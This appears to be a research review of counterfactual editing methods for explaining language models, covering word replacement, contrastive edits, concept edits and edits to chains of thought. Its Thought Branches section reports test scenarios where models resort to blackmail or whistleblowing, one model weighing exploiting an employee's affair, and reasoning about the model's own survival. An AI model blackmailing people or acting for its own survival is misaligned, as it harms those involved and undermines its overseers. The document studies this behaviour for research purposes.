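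| Edit | Result | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "neither" | The script nor the acting is any good. | 1 |
| Fill the gap with the likeliest word | Neither the script nor the acting is any good. | 0 |
| Make a minimal fluent rewrite | Both the script and the acting are good. | 4 |
| Paraphrase freely | This is a well-written film with a fine cast. | nearly all |

Deleting "neither" changes only one word but leaves a sentence that few people would write. Filling the gap leaves the other words unchanged, but "nor" makes "neither" so predictable that the most likely infill is "neither" again. The rewrite is fluent and reverses the verdict, but it also changes "nor" and "is" and drops "any", so we can attribute its effect to the negation as a whole but not to "neither" alone. The paraphrase also changes vocabulary and emphasis.

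A replacement can most easily be fluent while changing only one word when few other words depend on that word. For example, "a superb film" can become "a recent film", which adds little sentiment of its own. Where grammar ties several words together, it is usually better to edit the whole construction and report one score for it than to score each word separately.

### Fluent replacements for generative models

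The case for fluency is stronger for some generative models than for the BERT classifiers that Pham and colleagues tested. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) edited film reviews and counted an edited text as out-of-distribution if it was less predictable to the model than 99% of the original sentences. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on such reviews, at most 2.3% of texts with words erased were out-of-distribution. For the general instruction-following version, the share was 20% to 81%, depending on which explanation method had picked the words, and more than 93% when mask symbols replaced the words. When other language models filled the gaps, it was only 1% to 11%. The test measures only predictability, so it favours fluent text by design, but it does show that the mask symbol's good results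 with BERT do not necessarily carry over to other models.

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) uses replacement to explain why a text generation model produced a particular next token.

1. Give every token in the context a random importance score.
2. Choose 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with words that RoBERTa predicts.
3. Measure how far the probability of the original next token falls.
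4. Raise the scores of the replaced tokens and lower those of the others in proportion to the fall. If the probability rises, do the reverse.
5. Repeat until the model still ranks the original next token among its top three after the method replaces the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores.

In one test, the context mentions arriving in Tennessee and later staying in "my favorite city", and the model continues with "Nashville". The method correctly singles out "Tennessee" and "city". This case favours the method because many other places could replace "Tennessee", so a replacement usually removes the hint.

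Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on three tasks and six models, which had 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They used versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency that set random parts of the words' embeddings to zero. Comprehensiveness does this more often for words with high scores, and sufficiency for words with low scores. ReAGent had the best average in 17 of 18 comparisons. These tests make different edits from ReAGent's, so the bias that Pham and colleagues found is less of a concern here.

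But the advantage may not come from fluency. In an appendix, Zhao and Shan replaced RoBERTa's words with random ones from the vocabulary. Random words gave higher comprehensiveness for all six models and higher sufficiency for four of them. Zhao and Shan say that the alternatives to RoBERTa performed poorly, but that describes their speed better than their scores. Random words needed 3,126 to 4,878 steps on average, compared with 108 to 364 for RoBERTa. The extra steps may have improved the scores by averaging over more edits. Running both versions for the same number of steps would show whether plausible words make the explanation more faithful or only quicker to compute.

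## Small edits that change the answer, and edits to whole concepts

The replacements discussed so far measure how much a word contributed to the model's answer, but people often want to know why the model gave that answer instead of a particular other one. A contrastive edit is a small change to the text that moves the prediction from the actual answer to a named alternative. Methods that search for such edits usually also require the edited text to stay fluent.

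### Why this answer and not that one?

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, base their method on research into how people explain things. People who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind, and that alternative determines which causes are worth mentioning. Suppose the question is "Where can you find a clean pillow case that is not in use?" and the answer is "the drawer". If someone asks why the answer isn't "on the bed", the relevant words are "not in use", and deleting "not" would make the bed a good answer. If they ask why it isn't "in the laundry hamper", the relevant word is "clean", and the edit changes it to "dirty".

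People also tend to mention only a few causes, which is the argument for small edits. This part of the justification is weaker, because people choose causes for relevance as well as brevity, and the smallest edit that changes the answer may not be the most relevant.

### How MiCE finds an edit

MiCE first trains an editor, then uses it to search.

1. In each training text, mask 20% to 55% of the tokens, choosing those to which the classifier's score for the label is most sensitive.
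2. Train T5, a language model that fills gaps, to restore the masked words when it receives the remaining text with the label in front. This is the editor.
3. For a text that needs explaining, choose the alternative label. The experiments used the classifier's second choice.
4. Mask part of the text, put the alternative label in front and let the editor propose 15 ways to fill the gaps.
5. Try four masking rates between 0% and 55%, using a binary search to find a low rate at which some proposal changes the prediction to the alternative.
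6. If no proposal works, keep the three most promising texts and edit them again, for up to three rounds.

Ross and colleagues tested RoBERTa classifiers and report three measures. The flip rate is the share of texts for which the search succeeds. The size of an edit is the number of words inserted, deleted or substituted, divided by the length of the original. For fluency, they divide T5's average loss on the edited text by its loss on the original, so a ratio of 1 means the two are equally predictable.

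| Dataset | Flip rate | Size | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 100% | 0.173 | 0.981 |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99.2% | 0.261 | 0.968 |
| RACE, multiple-choice reading questions | 91.5% | 0.331 | 0.981 |

The edits are small in large part because the editor is given the target label. Without labels in either stage, edits to film reviews still flipped 99.4% of predictions, but their average size rose from 0.173 to 0.369.

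Human edits to 76 film reviews had an average size of 0.149, and MiCE's edits to the same reviews averaged 0.179. But MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed, so one prediction can have several quite different contrastive explanations. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that MiCE's edits aren't strictly minimal, because part of an edit might be enough to change the prediction. Undoing the changes one at a time, and keeping each reversal that preserves the new prediction, would remove some of the excess with little extra computation.

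### What smallness lets through

A small edit can change a model's prediction without explaining much about it. For example, changing "superb" to "suberb" might flip a classifier's prediction if the classifier has never seen that misspelling. Researchers call such edits adversarial examples when they make a model switch to a wrong answer although the right answer hasn't changed. A fluency constraint should exclude most typos, but a swap between near-synonyms can satisfy it.

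*FITCF* (Wang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) compares ways to generate edits, including an adversarial method, BAE, which swaps individual words for others that BERT suggests. FIZLE asks a language model to name the important words and then edit the text. The paper's own method, FitCF, takes the important words from a method such as LIME and adds worked examples to the prompt. These are some of the results on news articles, which had an average perplexity of 95.72 before editing.

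| Method | Flip rate | Size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 19.5% | 0.12 | 168.44 |
| FIZLE, Llama3-8B | 93.5% | 0.61 | 123.67 |
| FIZLE, Qwen2.5-32B | 49.0% | 1.14 | 53.07 |
| FitCF with LIME, Llama3-8B | 95.5% | 0.19 | 75.15 |

BAE makes the smallest edits, but it rarely succeeds and makes the text much less natural. FIZLE with Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest perplexity, but its edits involve more words than the original text contains, so the result is a new article. Low perplexity alone therefore doesn't make an edit good, and MiCE's target of matching the original's predictability is more sensible.

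Requiring that the right answer change too would exclude adversarial edits, but it would also exclude the most informative edit that Ross and colleagues found. Their classifier labelled an enthusiastic film review positive, and MiCE changed the label to negative by changing the rating at the end from "7/10" to "4/10". Most readers would still call the review positive. In 902 very small edits, ratings were among the tokens that MiCE inserted or removed most often relative to their frequency, which suggests that the classifier had learned to rely on them. Ross and colleagues add that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review that contains a rating. The edit doesn't show this, but one could test it by keeping the rating and reversing the opinion in the rest of the review.

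### Writing the answer into the text

Because the editor receives the alternative label, it can write that label into the text. In a RACE passage, Linda tells Ann she will meet her at the train station, and the model answers that Ann is travelling "by train". To get the answer "on foot", MiCE changed the passage so that Linda would meet Ann "at your home on foot". Another edit moved a post about baseball stadiums to the category "alt", which in this dataset consists of posts about atheism, by replacing several names with "Atheists". The edited post included "The New York Football Atheists had moved to MetLife Stadium".

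These edits resemble the fragments that just state the answer. They show that the model responds to the words "on foot" or "Atheists", but they reveal little about why it gave its original answer. The usual measures don't penalise them. Adding "The answer is on foot." to a 300-word passage is an edit of size 5/300, about 0.017, far below MiCE's average of 0.331 on RACE, and it would hardly affect the passage's average fluency.

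Forbidding all new words would be too strict, because insertions can expose faults that highlighting cannot. Ross and colleagues trained a RACE model on data in which 10% of the passages had "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the right answer. The model was as accurate as the normal one, at 84%, but 17.2% of MiCE's edits inserted the phrase. Highlighting could not have revealed the phrase in passages that lacked it. However, the editor may have learned the phrase from the altered training data, so the result needs a comparison with edits for the normal model. A narrower rule would forbid only the words of the alternative answer and their close synonyms. This rule suits question answering better than sentiment classification, where almost any useful edit has to add praise or criticism.

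### When the output is a text

Contrastive edits assume that the model gives one of a few answers. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* lists four difficulties in applying the idea to generated text, with a solution for each:

- The output is a whole text, not a label. A second model, the downstream classifier, therefore scores the output for one property, such as toxicity.
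- Older methods treat the input as an unordered set of features. The investigator instead chooses meaningful units, such as words, sentences or entire documents.
- Something has to take the place of the removed unit. The method allows replacements other than its usual underscores.
- The same prompt can produce different outputs. The method therefore runs each prompt many times, combines the scores and checks whether the result crosses a threshold.

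In 100 runs of GPT-2, an early language model, the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog" produced stories with negative sentiment on average. Removing "horrible" made the average positive, so that word explains the negative average. But many of the new stories were still negative. If the user had wanted very negative stories to almost never appear, removing "horrible" might not have been enough. The explanation therefore depends on the chosen score and threshold.

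The algorithm masks each unit in turn and reports any that brings the score below the threshold by itself. It then tries combinations of the remaining units, smallest first, and skips any that contain an explanation it has already found. So no smaller part of a reported explanation is enough to bring the score below the threshold, at least according to the sampled scores.

Those scores are noisy. One case study had models write news stories from headlines and counted how many of ten stories a classifier labelled right-leaning. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", a Llama model produced eight such stories. Masking "RFK" reduced this to three, which is below the threshold of five, so "RFK" counts as an explanation. Masking "accusation" and "after" together also reduced it to three. Suppose, however, that the true rate is 60% and masking has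 no effect. Each masked version then has a probability of about 0.17 of scoring below five, and the chance that at least one of the ten words passes by luck is

1 − 0.83¹⁰ ≈ 0.84

A retest of each explanation with fresh samples would remove many such flukes.

For a second model, OLMo, the count fell from eight to zero or one when the method masked any one of five words, including "to". Chance does not explain these drops. Perhaps underscores in a headline make OLMo write a different kind of text. Inserting underscores without hiding a word would test this.

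The explanations do contain some real information. The researchers collected the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines, and found 100 new headlines rich in those words. OLMo's stories were right-leaning 49.8% of the time for these headlines, compared with 38.3% for random headlines. Replacing the words with synonyms lowered the rate to 31.4%. The evidence is weaker in a third case study, in which the researchers masked sentences in story prompts. Paraphrasing the sentences that the explanations identified reduced the average negative sentiment from 0.39 to 0.28, but paraphrasing random sentences reduced it to 0.31.

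### Models that edit their own inputs

An investigator can ask the model itself for the edit instead of running a search. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three stages. The model classifies a text, edits it as little as possible so that its own prediction would change, and then classifies the edited text. The study used film reviews and SNLI sentence pairs, and ten models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. The flip rates of the smallest and largest models in each family, averaged over three ways of asking, were as follows.

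| Task and family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama | 4.2% (1 billion parameters) | 89.3% (70 billion) |
| Film reviews, Qwen | 12.4% (1.5 billion) | 87.3% (72 billion) |
| SNLI, Llama | 19.8% (1 billion) | 88.5% (70 billion) |
| SNLI, Qwen | 51.4% (1.5 billion) | 93.6% (72 billion) |

Each doubling of model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made a larger share of their changes inside the passages that people had marked as evidence, but this share was only 50% to 59% even for the largest models.

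The basic prompt asked directly for an edit. A second version kept the classification and the edit in one conversation, and it had the highest flip rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. A third, rationale-guided version made the model list the important words first and then change only those. Its edits overlapped most with human evidence in 15 of the 20 combinations and stayed closest to the original in 15. Kalyvas and colleagues write that this version lowers faithfulness, but that is true only compared with the single conversation. Averaging their 20 results gives flip rates of 61.8% for the basic prompt, 65.4% for the single conversation and 62.9% for the rationale-guided version. For the two largest Qwen models, though, the rationale-guided version did worse than the basic prompt on both tasks.

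Kalyvas and colleagues treat the flip rate as a measure of faithfulness, but a model may not need insight into itself to achieve a high one. In their sample prompt, "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" becomes "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising". Any competent writer could produce this edit without knowing which words the model had relied on. One could check whether a model's own edits flip its predictions more often than edits by another model of similar ability. If they don't, the flip rate mostly measures general skill at the task.

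### Restaurant reviews with one aspect changed

All these methods define an edit by the words it changes. But the question is often about a concept, such as a patient's age or a restaurant's service, which may appear in one word or across several sentences.

For *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers made such edits by hand to 2,299 restaurant reviews. Each edit changed one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unknown, while keeping everything else the same. In a simplified example, the original is "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Changing the service to positive gives "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter." Changing it to unknown gives "Excellent lobster and decor." The dataset has 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five other workers labelled every aspect of each text and rated the text from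 one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label for the edited aspect matched the intended one.

Some of these edits are large by MiCE's measure. The normalised edit distances peak at about 0.28 and again at about 0.77, so workers often had to rewrite much of a review to change one aspect.

The effect of a concept on a model is the difference between the model's outputs for the two versions of a review. Abraham and colleagues averaged these differences for a BERT classifier and compared them with the change in human ratings.

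| Aspect changed from negative to positive | Change in human rating | Change in BERT's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

BERT gives service and ambiance noticeably more weight than people do, which an accuracy score would not reveal.

Researchers can also use the dataset to test explanation methods, by comparing the effect a method predicts with the effect of the human edit. Most methods did worse than a simple baseline, which finds another real review with the desired combination of aspects and uses the model's output for that review. The baseline had an advantage because it was given the change being tested and estimated labels for all four aspects, while several of the other methods had neither. Even so, the result is poor for methods that are supposed to measure the influence of concepts.

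*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) calls the human edits approximate counterfactuals, since nobody can know what the same customer would have written after a meal with better service. Such data is also rare. *MCCE* (2024), which examines explanations that leave out one or two of the four aspects, describes CEBaB as the only dataset of this kind its researchers knew of.

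### Comparing the effect of a concept with the explanation

Language models can also explain their answers in words, and these explanations usually mention concepts. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test whether the concepts a model mentions are the ones that affect its answer. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job, and it picked the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it picked the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time, yet none of its explanations for either version mentioned gender.

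Their general method calculates two numbers for each concept in a question:

- The causal effect is the average difference between the model's answers to the original question and to versions in which the concept has another value. They measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same.
- The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations, for the original and edited questions, that treat the concept as a reason.

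The faithfulness score is the correlation between these numbers across concepts, so the best possible score is 1. Another model, GPT-4o, lists the concepts, writes the edited questions and identifies which concepts influenced the answer, according to the explanation. Matton and colleagues collected 50 responses to each version of a question. They used a statistical model that pools information across questions, because a single question has few concepts.

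They applied the method to 30 questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and 30 patient cases from medical exams. On BBQ, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. On the medical cases, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, respectively. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely (GPT-3.5's on BBQ runs from 0.42 to 1.00), so the ranking of the models is uncertain.

The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man checking the oven at a bake sale and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, then asks who is generally incompetent. The numbers for two of the models were as follows.

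| Concept | GPT-3.5, effect | GPT-3.5, credited | GPT-4o, effect | GPT-4o, credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

Both models almost always declined to choose and called the question ambiguous. When the edit removed the men's wealth, both often chose the man asking for help, although the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues conclude that safety training had taught the models to be cautious when a question mentions social groups, and that the explanations concealed this. GPT-4o's correlation on this question was −0.34, but GPT-3.5's was 0.72 even though it also failed to mention an influential concept, so a high correlation does not rule out a serious omission.

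### Deleting what the explanation leaves out

Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, use concept edits to change the answer so that it fits the explanation. Their method has four steps:

1. A helper model lists the concepts in the question.
2. The target model answers and explains its answer, and the helper identifies the concepts that the explanation credits.
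3. The helper deletes the other concepts from the question.
4. The target model answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and the user receives this answer and its explanation.

In the nursing example, the explanation includes age and skills as reasons for the choice, but not gender. The helper deletes the genders, and the model chooses again.

Luo and colleagues state two conditions under which no identified concept can influence the final answer without the model crediting it. The helper must work correctly, and the model must credit the same concepts in both explanations. If the model credits age in the first explanation but not in the second, age remains in the question and may still influence the answer.

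They tested the method on two kinds of question. The first consists of factual questions with a hint from the user, such as "I like 'implausible' out of all the options", and includes only cases in which the hint had changed the model's answer. The second consists of 100 BBQ questions. One measure is Matton and colleagues' faithfulness score, with a simpler distance between answers. The other, normalised simulatability gain, is based on a predictor model that guesses how the target model will answer a related question, with and without seeing its explanation:

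gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 60% to 70%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. A negative gain means the explanation lowered the predictor's accuracy.

| Questions and model | Faithfulness score, before and after | Simulatability gain, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Hints, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.274, 0.873 | −0.083, 0.211 |
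| Hints, Gemma-4-12B | 0.335, 0.924 | −0.190, 0.125 |
| BBQ, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780, 0.786 | 0.006, 0.010 |
| BBQ, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733, 0.803 | 0.054, 0.041 |
| BBQ, Gemma-4-12B | 0.622, 0.819 | 0.102, 0.134 |

The improvement on questions with hints is large. Telling the model to ignore the user's opinion helped much less, raising the faithfulness scores only to 0.475 and 0.574. However, hints are an easy case, because each is a separate sentence that the helper can delete without changing the question. The method also improves the faithfulness score partly by construction, since changing a hint can have little effect if the method then deletes it, so the simulatability gain is a more independent check.

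On BBQ, the uncertainty ranges overlap and one gain became smaller. The number of influential concepts missing from the explanations fell from 12 to 6 for Qwen3.5-27B. It did not fall for Qwen3.5-9B, because that model credited different concepts on different runs, so the second condition failed. The method also does not address concepts that an explanation credits but that had no effect, so Luo and colleagues combined it with a prompt that makes the model split the question into parts and answer each separately. This raised the faithfulness scores on BBQ to between 0.801 and 0.890.

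The method suits cases where the omitted concept should not matter, such as gender in hiring, but in other cases it could delete something important. In one of Matton and colleagues' medical questions, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, but the explanations never mentioned it. Luo and colleagues' method would delete this information, and the model would then give advice without it. The new explanation might be more complete, but it would explain a different answer.

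### When clues to the deleted concept remain

Deleting a concept is harder than deleting a word. GPT-4o edited one medical question to remove the patient's gender. It deleted "man" from "a 34-year-old man" but left "he" and "his" in the sentences that followed, so the edited question still showed that the patient was male.

Suppose a model chooses between two job candidates. The first is described as "a 26-year-old woman. She enjoys helping people and plays for a netball club", and the second candidate's description stays fixed. The model chooses the first candidate with probability 0.70 if the text says the candidate is a woman and 0.30 if it says the candidate is a man. If the text only suggests a gender, the probability is 0.30 + 0.40p, where p is the probability, given the text, that the candidate is a woman. These numbers are invented.

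| Edit | p | Probability of choosing the candidate | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.70 | (original) |
| Delete "woman" | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Also change "she" to "the candidate" | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Also change "netball club" to "sports club" | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Change to "man", "he" and "football club" | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The first deletion would suggest that gender has no effect, although it has a large one. In Luo and colleagues' method, the same error would let gender influence the second answer even though the helper was supposed to have removed it. Even the version without clues may understate the effect, because a model that associates nurses with women might treat p as 0.8. Swapping the value avoids this problem, so it is the better edit when a clear alternative exists.

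The opposite mistake is to change too much. When asked to remove a patient's vital signs, GPT-4o also deleted the body mass index, which the instruction had not listed. In another case, it removed an ultrasound result but left the question asking about "this adnexal mass", which the scan had revealed.

A clean concept edit would have to meet at least four requirements:

1. It changes every expression of the concept, including pronouns and any mention in the answer options. Luo and colleagues renamed the people in BBQ "Person 1" and "Person 2" partly because the original options described them by the very attributes under study.
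2. It preserves the other concepts, even when one phrase expresses two. Removing the gender from "a gay man" should leave "gay".
3. The edited question still makes sense.
4. A reader or classifier that sees only the edited text cannot guess the removed value better than it could from general expectations alone.

CEBaB's workers checked the first two by labelling all four aspects of every edited review. The fourth is a stronger test, because readers can infer a concept from a text that never mentions it.

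These requirements can conflict. Netball is a hobby as well as a clue to gender, so changing it to "sports club" removes some information about the hobby too. An employer who wants gender to have no influence, direct or indirect, should remove the clue. A researcher who wants to know the effect of stating the candidate's gender should keep the hobby and swap only "woman" and "she". This may produce a less typical candidate, such as a man who plays netball.

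## Editing a model's own reasoning

The model writes its own chain of thought, whereas someone else wrote the question that a concept edit changes, so the model may react to an inserted sentence that it would not have written. If it continues reasoning after the edit, it can also restore what the investigator removed or correct what they changed.

*Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models detected edits to their reasoning with only very modest accuracy and struggled to say what had changed. They did about as well on other models' reasoning as on their own, which suggests that they notice text that fits badly rather than recognise their own writing. Asking models directly about edits can also mislead, because they tend to answer "yes" to such questions, as *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) notes. But a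 model can react to an edit without being asked about it, and that reaction can change its answer.

### Four edits from 2023

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) introduced the edits that most later work builds on and illustrated them with the question of what 5! equals.

| Edit | Reasoning the model receives | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5! = 1×2×3×4×5. 1×2×3×4×5 = 120. So the final answer is 120. | |
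| Truncation | 5! = 1×2×3×4×5. | Whether later steps still affect the answer |
| Mistake | The product becomes 100, and the model writes the rest | Whether the model uses what the step says |
| Paraphrase | "Times" replaces each × | Whether the exact wording hides a code |
| Filler | Only dots | Whether extra computation alone helps |

The experiments used a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with chains that averaged four sentences. The model's reliance on its reasoning varied widely. Its answers with the full chain differed from its answers with no chain more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Paraphrasing the chain hardly affected accuracy, and filler made of rows of dots did not improve it. On two sets, the filler lowered accuracy slightly, perhaps because it was outside the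 training distribution.

A changed answer can reflect the broken format of the reasoning as well as the missing content. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that disrupting the format changes behaviour by itself, so the raw share of changed answers substantially overstates how much a model depends on its reasoning. A modest but reliable effect remained when partial reasoning was compared with neutral filler.

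An unchanged answer is ambiguous too. In one of Lanham and colleagues' problems, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. After an edit changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues describe this as choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer. If the model had chosen 7.2%, the test would have recorded no effect, even though the mistake had changed the calculation. An answer could also stay the same because the model noticed the mistake and corrected it.

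### Models that repair the damage

Current reasoning models often correct such mistakes. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) edited the chains of nine models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used 600 mathematics problems that every model had solved, and smaller sets of science and logic problems. They interrupted each chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, made one of seven edits and sampled eight continuations. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations were correct.

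The table shows how much each edit changed the length of the chain for one model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Edit | Change in length |
|---|---|
| Add a correct step by another model | +1% |
| Paraphrase the chain so far | −62% |
| Replace a step with text from Wikipedia | +54% |
| Insert random characters into a step | +6% |
| Add an incorrect step | +10% |
| Add a false mathematical fact | +15% |
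| Replace a step with the start of unrelated reasoning | +22% |

The models were nearly always robust to the edits, and the strongest kept more than 99% accuracy after five incorrect steps in a row. After the Wikipedia text, the 14-billion-parameter model wrote that slavery had nothing to do with its problem about a two-digit number, and went back to solving it. Expressions of doubt, such as "Wait", became more common right after most edits and returned to their usual rate within about five sentences.

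These results make the mistake test hard to interpret for current models. If a false step doesn't change the answer, the model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have detected the error and rejected the step. An investigator can distinguish the two by reading the continuation, or by stopping the model before it can correct the error.

Paraphrasing, which is supposed to be harmless, reduced accuracy most consistently. It removed expressions of doubt, which made up 15.3% of sentences in ordinary chains but only 6.8% in paraphrased ones. The models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. An experiment on logic problems supports this. Adding "Wait" after an early piece of unrelated reasoning raised robustness by 20.5 points, but the gain was at most a few points for most other edits.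 The comparison between edits is uneven because the paraphrase rewrote the whole chain up to the interruption, while the others changed or added a single step.

The length results need a further control, in which a model is interrupted and restarted without an edit. Paraphrasing shortened the chains of seven models but more than tripled those of the other two. For one of these two, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, even adding a correct step made the chains about five times as long. Interrupting and restarting this model may change its behaviour regardless of the edit.

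### On-policy and off-policy edits

If models treat inserted text as foreign, an investigator can try to insert only sentences that the model might have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text after the reasoning that precedes it. Other edits are off-policy, such as inserting a handwritten sentence or one from a different context.

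To make an on-policy edit that expresses doubt, for example, they proceed as follows.

1. Cut the chain of thought at the chosen position.
2. Have the model generate a batch of possible next sentences.
3. Convert the sentences to embeddings and keep those whose meaning is close enough to doubt, measured by cosine similarity.
4. Insert one of these and let the model continue.

They compared these resampled sentences with off-policy insertions, which were handwritten, taken from other models' reasoning, or taken from another chain by the same model. Each sentence expressed an alternative, a consequence, doubt, an ethical concern, a pause or a question about the current approach. In the two test scenarios, a model with access to a company's emails may resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. The off-policy insertions hardly changed how often it did so. The resampled sentences had much larger effects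 and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

Macar and colleagues also examined the 128 characters before and after each insertion. They distinguished cases where the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it but kept its plan, or substantially changed its plan.

| Scenario and source of sentence | No effect | Acknowledged | Plan changed |
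|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail, resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Blackmail, handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail, other model | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% |
| Blackmail, same model, other chain | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% |
| Whistleblowing, resampled | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
| Whistleblowing, handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing, other model | 25.7% | 3.8% | 70.5% |
| Whistleblowing, same model, other chain | 17.8% | 4.5% | 77.8% |

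Models ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as most other kinds. In the blackmail scenario, however, they mostly just acknowledged the sentences more often. The share of changed plans was only 2.7 points higher than with handwritten sentences, compared with 8.9 points higher in the whistleblowing scenario. A changed plan is also not necessarily better. After the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model went from considering an employee's passcode to considering exploiting his affair.

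On mathematics problems, the ranking partly reversed. Models ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones, and handwritten sentences changed the plan more often (64.7% against 55.1%). Resampled sentences still had the highest average score on a five-point scale of local effect (3.84, against 3.49 for handwritten ones). Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. Their evidence for resampling is therefore good for open-ended decisions but mixed for mathematics.

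### What else a resampled sentence brings

The probabilities a language model assigns to a continuation depend on the preceding text, not on who wrote it. If an investigator typed exactly the sentence the model would have generated, those probabilities would be the same. The advantage of resampling must therefore come from the words it selects, which could differ from an investigator's in at least two ways.

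One is that resampled sentences fit the style and flow of the reasoning, as Macar and colleagues intend. The other is that they say more than handwritten ones. In the examples of doubt, the resampled sentence "However, that's speculative" follows an idea about someone borrowing a colleague's passcode, and the handwritten counterpart is "Actually, I'm not sure about this". The resampled sentence gives a reason to abandon a particular idea, while the handwritten one could refer to anything. For a pause, the resampled example appears to be "Alternatively, suggest a delay to reassess", which proposes an action to take in the scenario. The handwritten version is only an instruction to think more carefully.

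The filter in step 3 does not prevent this, because it checks only for the intended meaning and does not rule out others. Similarly, MiCE's editor could write "on foot" into a passage to obtain that answer. The large effects show that these particular sentences can change a decision, but not that doubt in general can.

Macar and colleagues also had an agent write sentences with access to the model's token probabilities. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, so making an insertion predictable is not enough to give it the same effect. This is a reason not to treat low perplexity, or the attainability score that builds on it, as proof that an edit is on-policy. But the result fits either explanation of the difference, since a likely sentence can still be vague. A more decisive test would be to rewrite each resampled sentence by hand, keeping its specific content and changing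 its style. If the effect remained, the content would be responsible.

### When a removed idea comes back

Resampling can also remove an idea. The investigator cuts the chain before sentence i, lets the model continue many times and keeps the continuations whose next sentence has a different meaning. Macar and colleagues define the importance of the sentence as

importance = KL(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

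where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the model may express the same idea a few sentences later, and the importance will then seem small. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* gives the extreme case of a strong model evaluating a logical expression. It can reach the right answer after resampling from any step, so no single step seems necessary.

Macar and colleagues therefore measure a sentence's resilience, which is how many rounds of resampling its content survives.

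1. Resample from the sentence's position to the end of the chain.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is similar enough, add one to the count and resample again from that sentence.
4. Stop when nothing similar appears or the count reaches a limit.

They then recalculate importance using only continuations in which the content never returns. They call this "counterfactual++" importance.

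Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reasoning chain about Chandler's bicycle contains the sentence "He still needs $400", and 95 of 100 continuations reach the correct answer of 25 weeks. After the investigator replaces the sentence, the same fact appears later in 90 of 100 continuations, and 89 of those reach the correct answer. The fact never appears in the other ten, and only two of them reach the correct answer.

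| Continuations counted | Correct | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 91% | 0.014 |
| The 10 in which the fact never returns | 20% | 1.91 |

In the real experiments, the first measure scored all kinds of sentence fairly similarly. The second gave higher scores to sentences that formulate a plan and near-zero scores (0.001 to 0.003) to statements about the model's own survival. These statements also disappeared after about one to four rounds.

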